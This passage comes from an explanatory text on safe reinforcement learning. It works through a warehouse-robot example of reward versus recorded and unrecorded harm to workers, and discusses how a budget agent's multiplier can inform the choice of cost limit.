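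Giving safety priority in the objective doesn't guarantee that an agent behaves safely while it is still learning. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that earlier algorithms of this kind were proven to converge eventually, but had no guarantee of safe behaviour before then.

### When to leave compensation alone

An agent's owner should sometimes want it to work faster when its environment becomes safer. The table shows the fixed-penalty warehouse robot after its hazard falls from 2 to 1, assuming that one unit of harm offsets one unit of reward. The table also includes the unrecorded harm to workers, which equals the square of the robot's speed.

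| Situation | Reward | Recorded harm | Harm to workers | Net, recorded harm only | Net, all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the upgrade, speed 2 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| After it, speed still 2 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| After it, speed 3 | 27 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

Speeding up raises the net benefit from 16 to 18 when no workers are nearby, even though the offset share is 1.25, but lowers it from 12 to 9 when workers are present. Even without workers, the robot should stay at a speed of 2 if a unit of harm counts for more than 1.4 units of reward.

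For a budget agent, the multiplier can help the owner check whether the limit still makes sense, as long as training hasn't rescaled the multiplier. When the hazard is 0.25 and the limit is 8, the multiplier is 0.24, so the last unit of harm allowed added only 0.24 units of reward. If one unit of harm counts as much as one unit of reward, the owner should lower the limit to 5.76. When the hazard is 1, the multiplier is 1.12, and the same reasoning supports raising the limit to 9.

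This check requires someone to decide what harm is worth, and designers often don't. Spoor and colleagues note that people commonly set cost limits arbitrarily. They also cite the argument that once a system meets its safety threshold, further improvement makes it no safer. That can be true of a motor that tolerates a certain load without damage, so a robot may as well use the full load. It isn't true of collisions with people, because each one does harm even when the total is below the limit.
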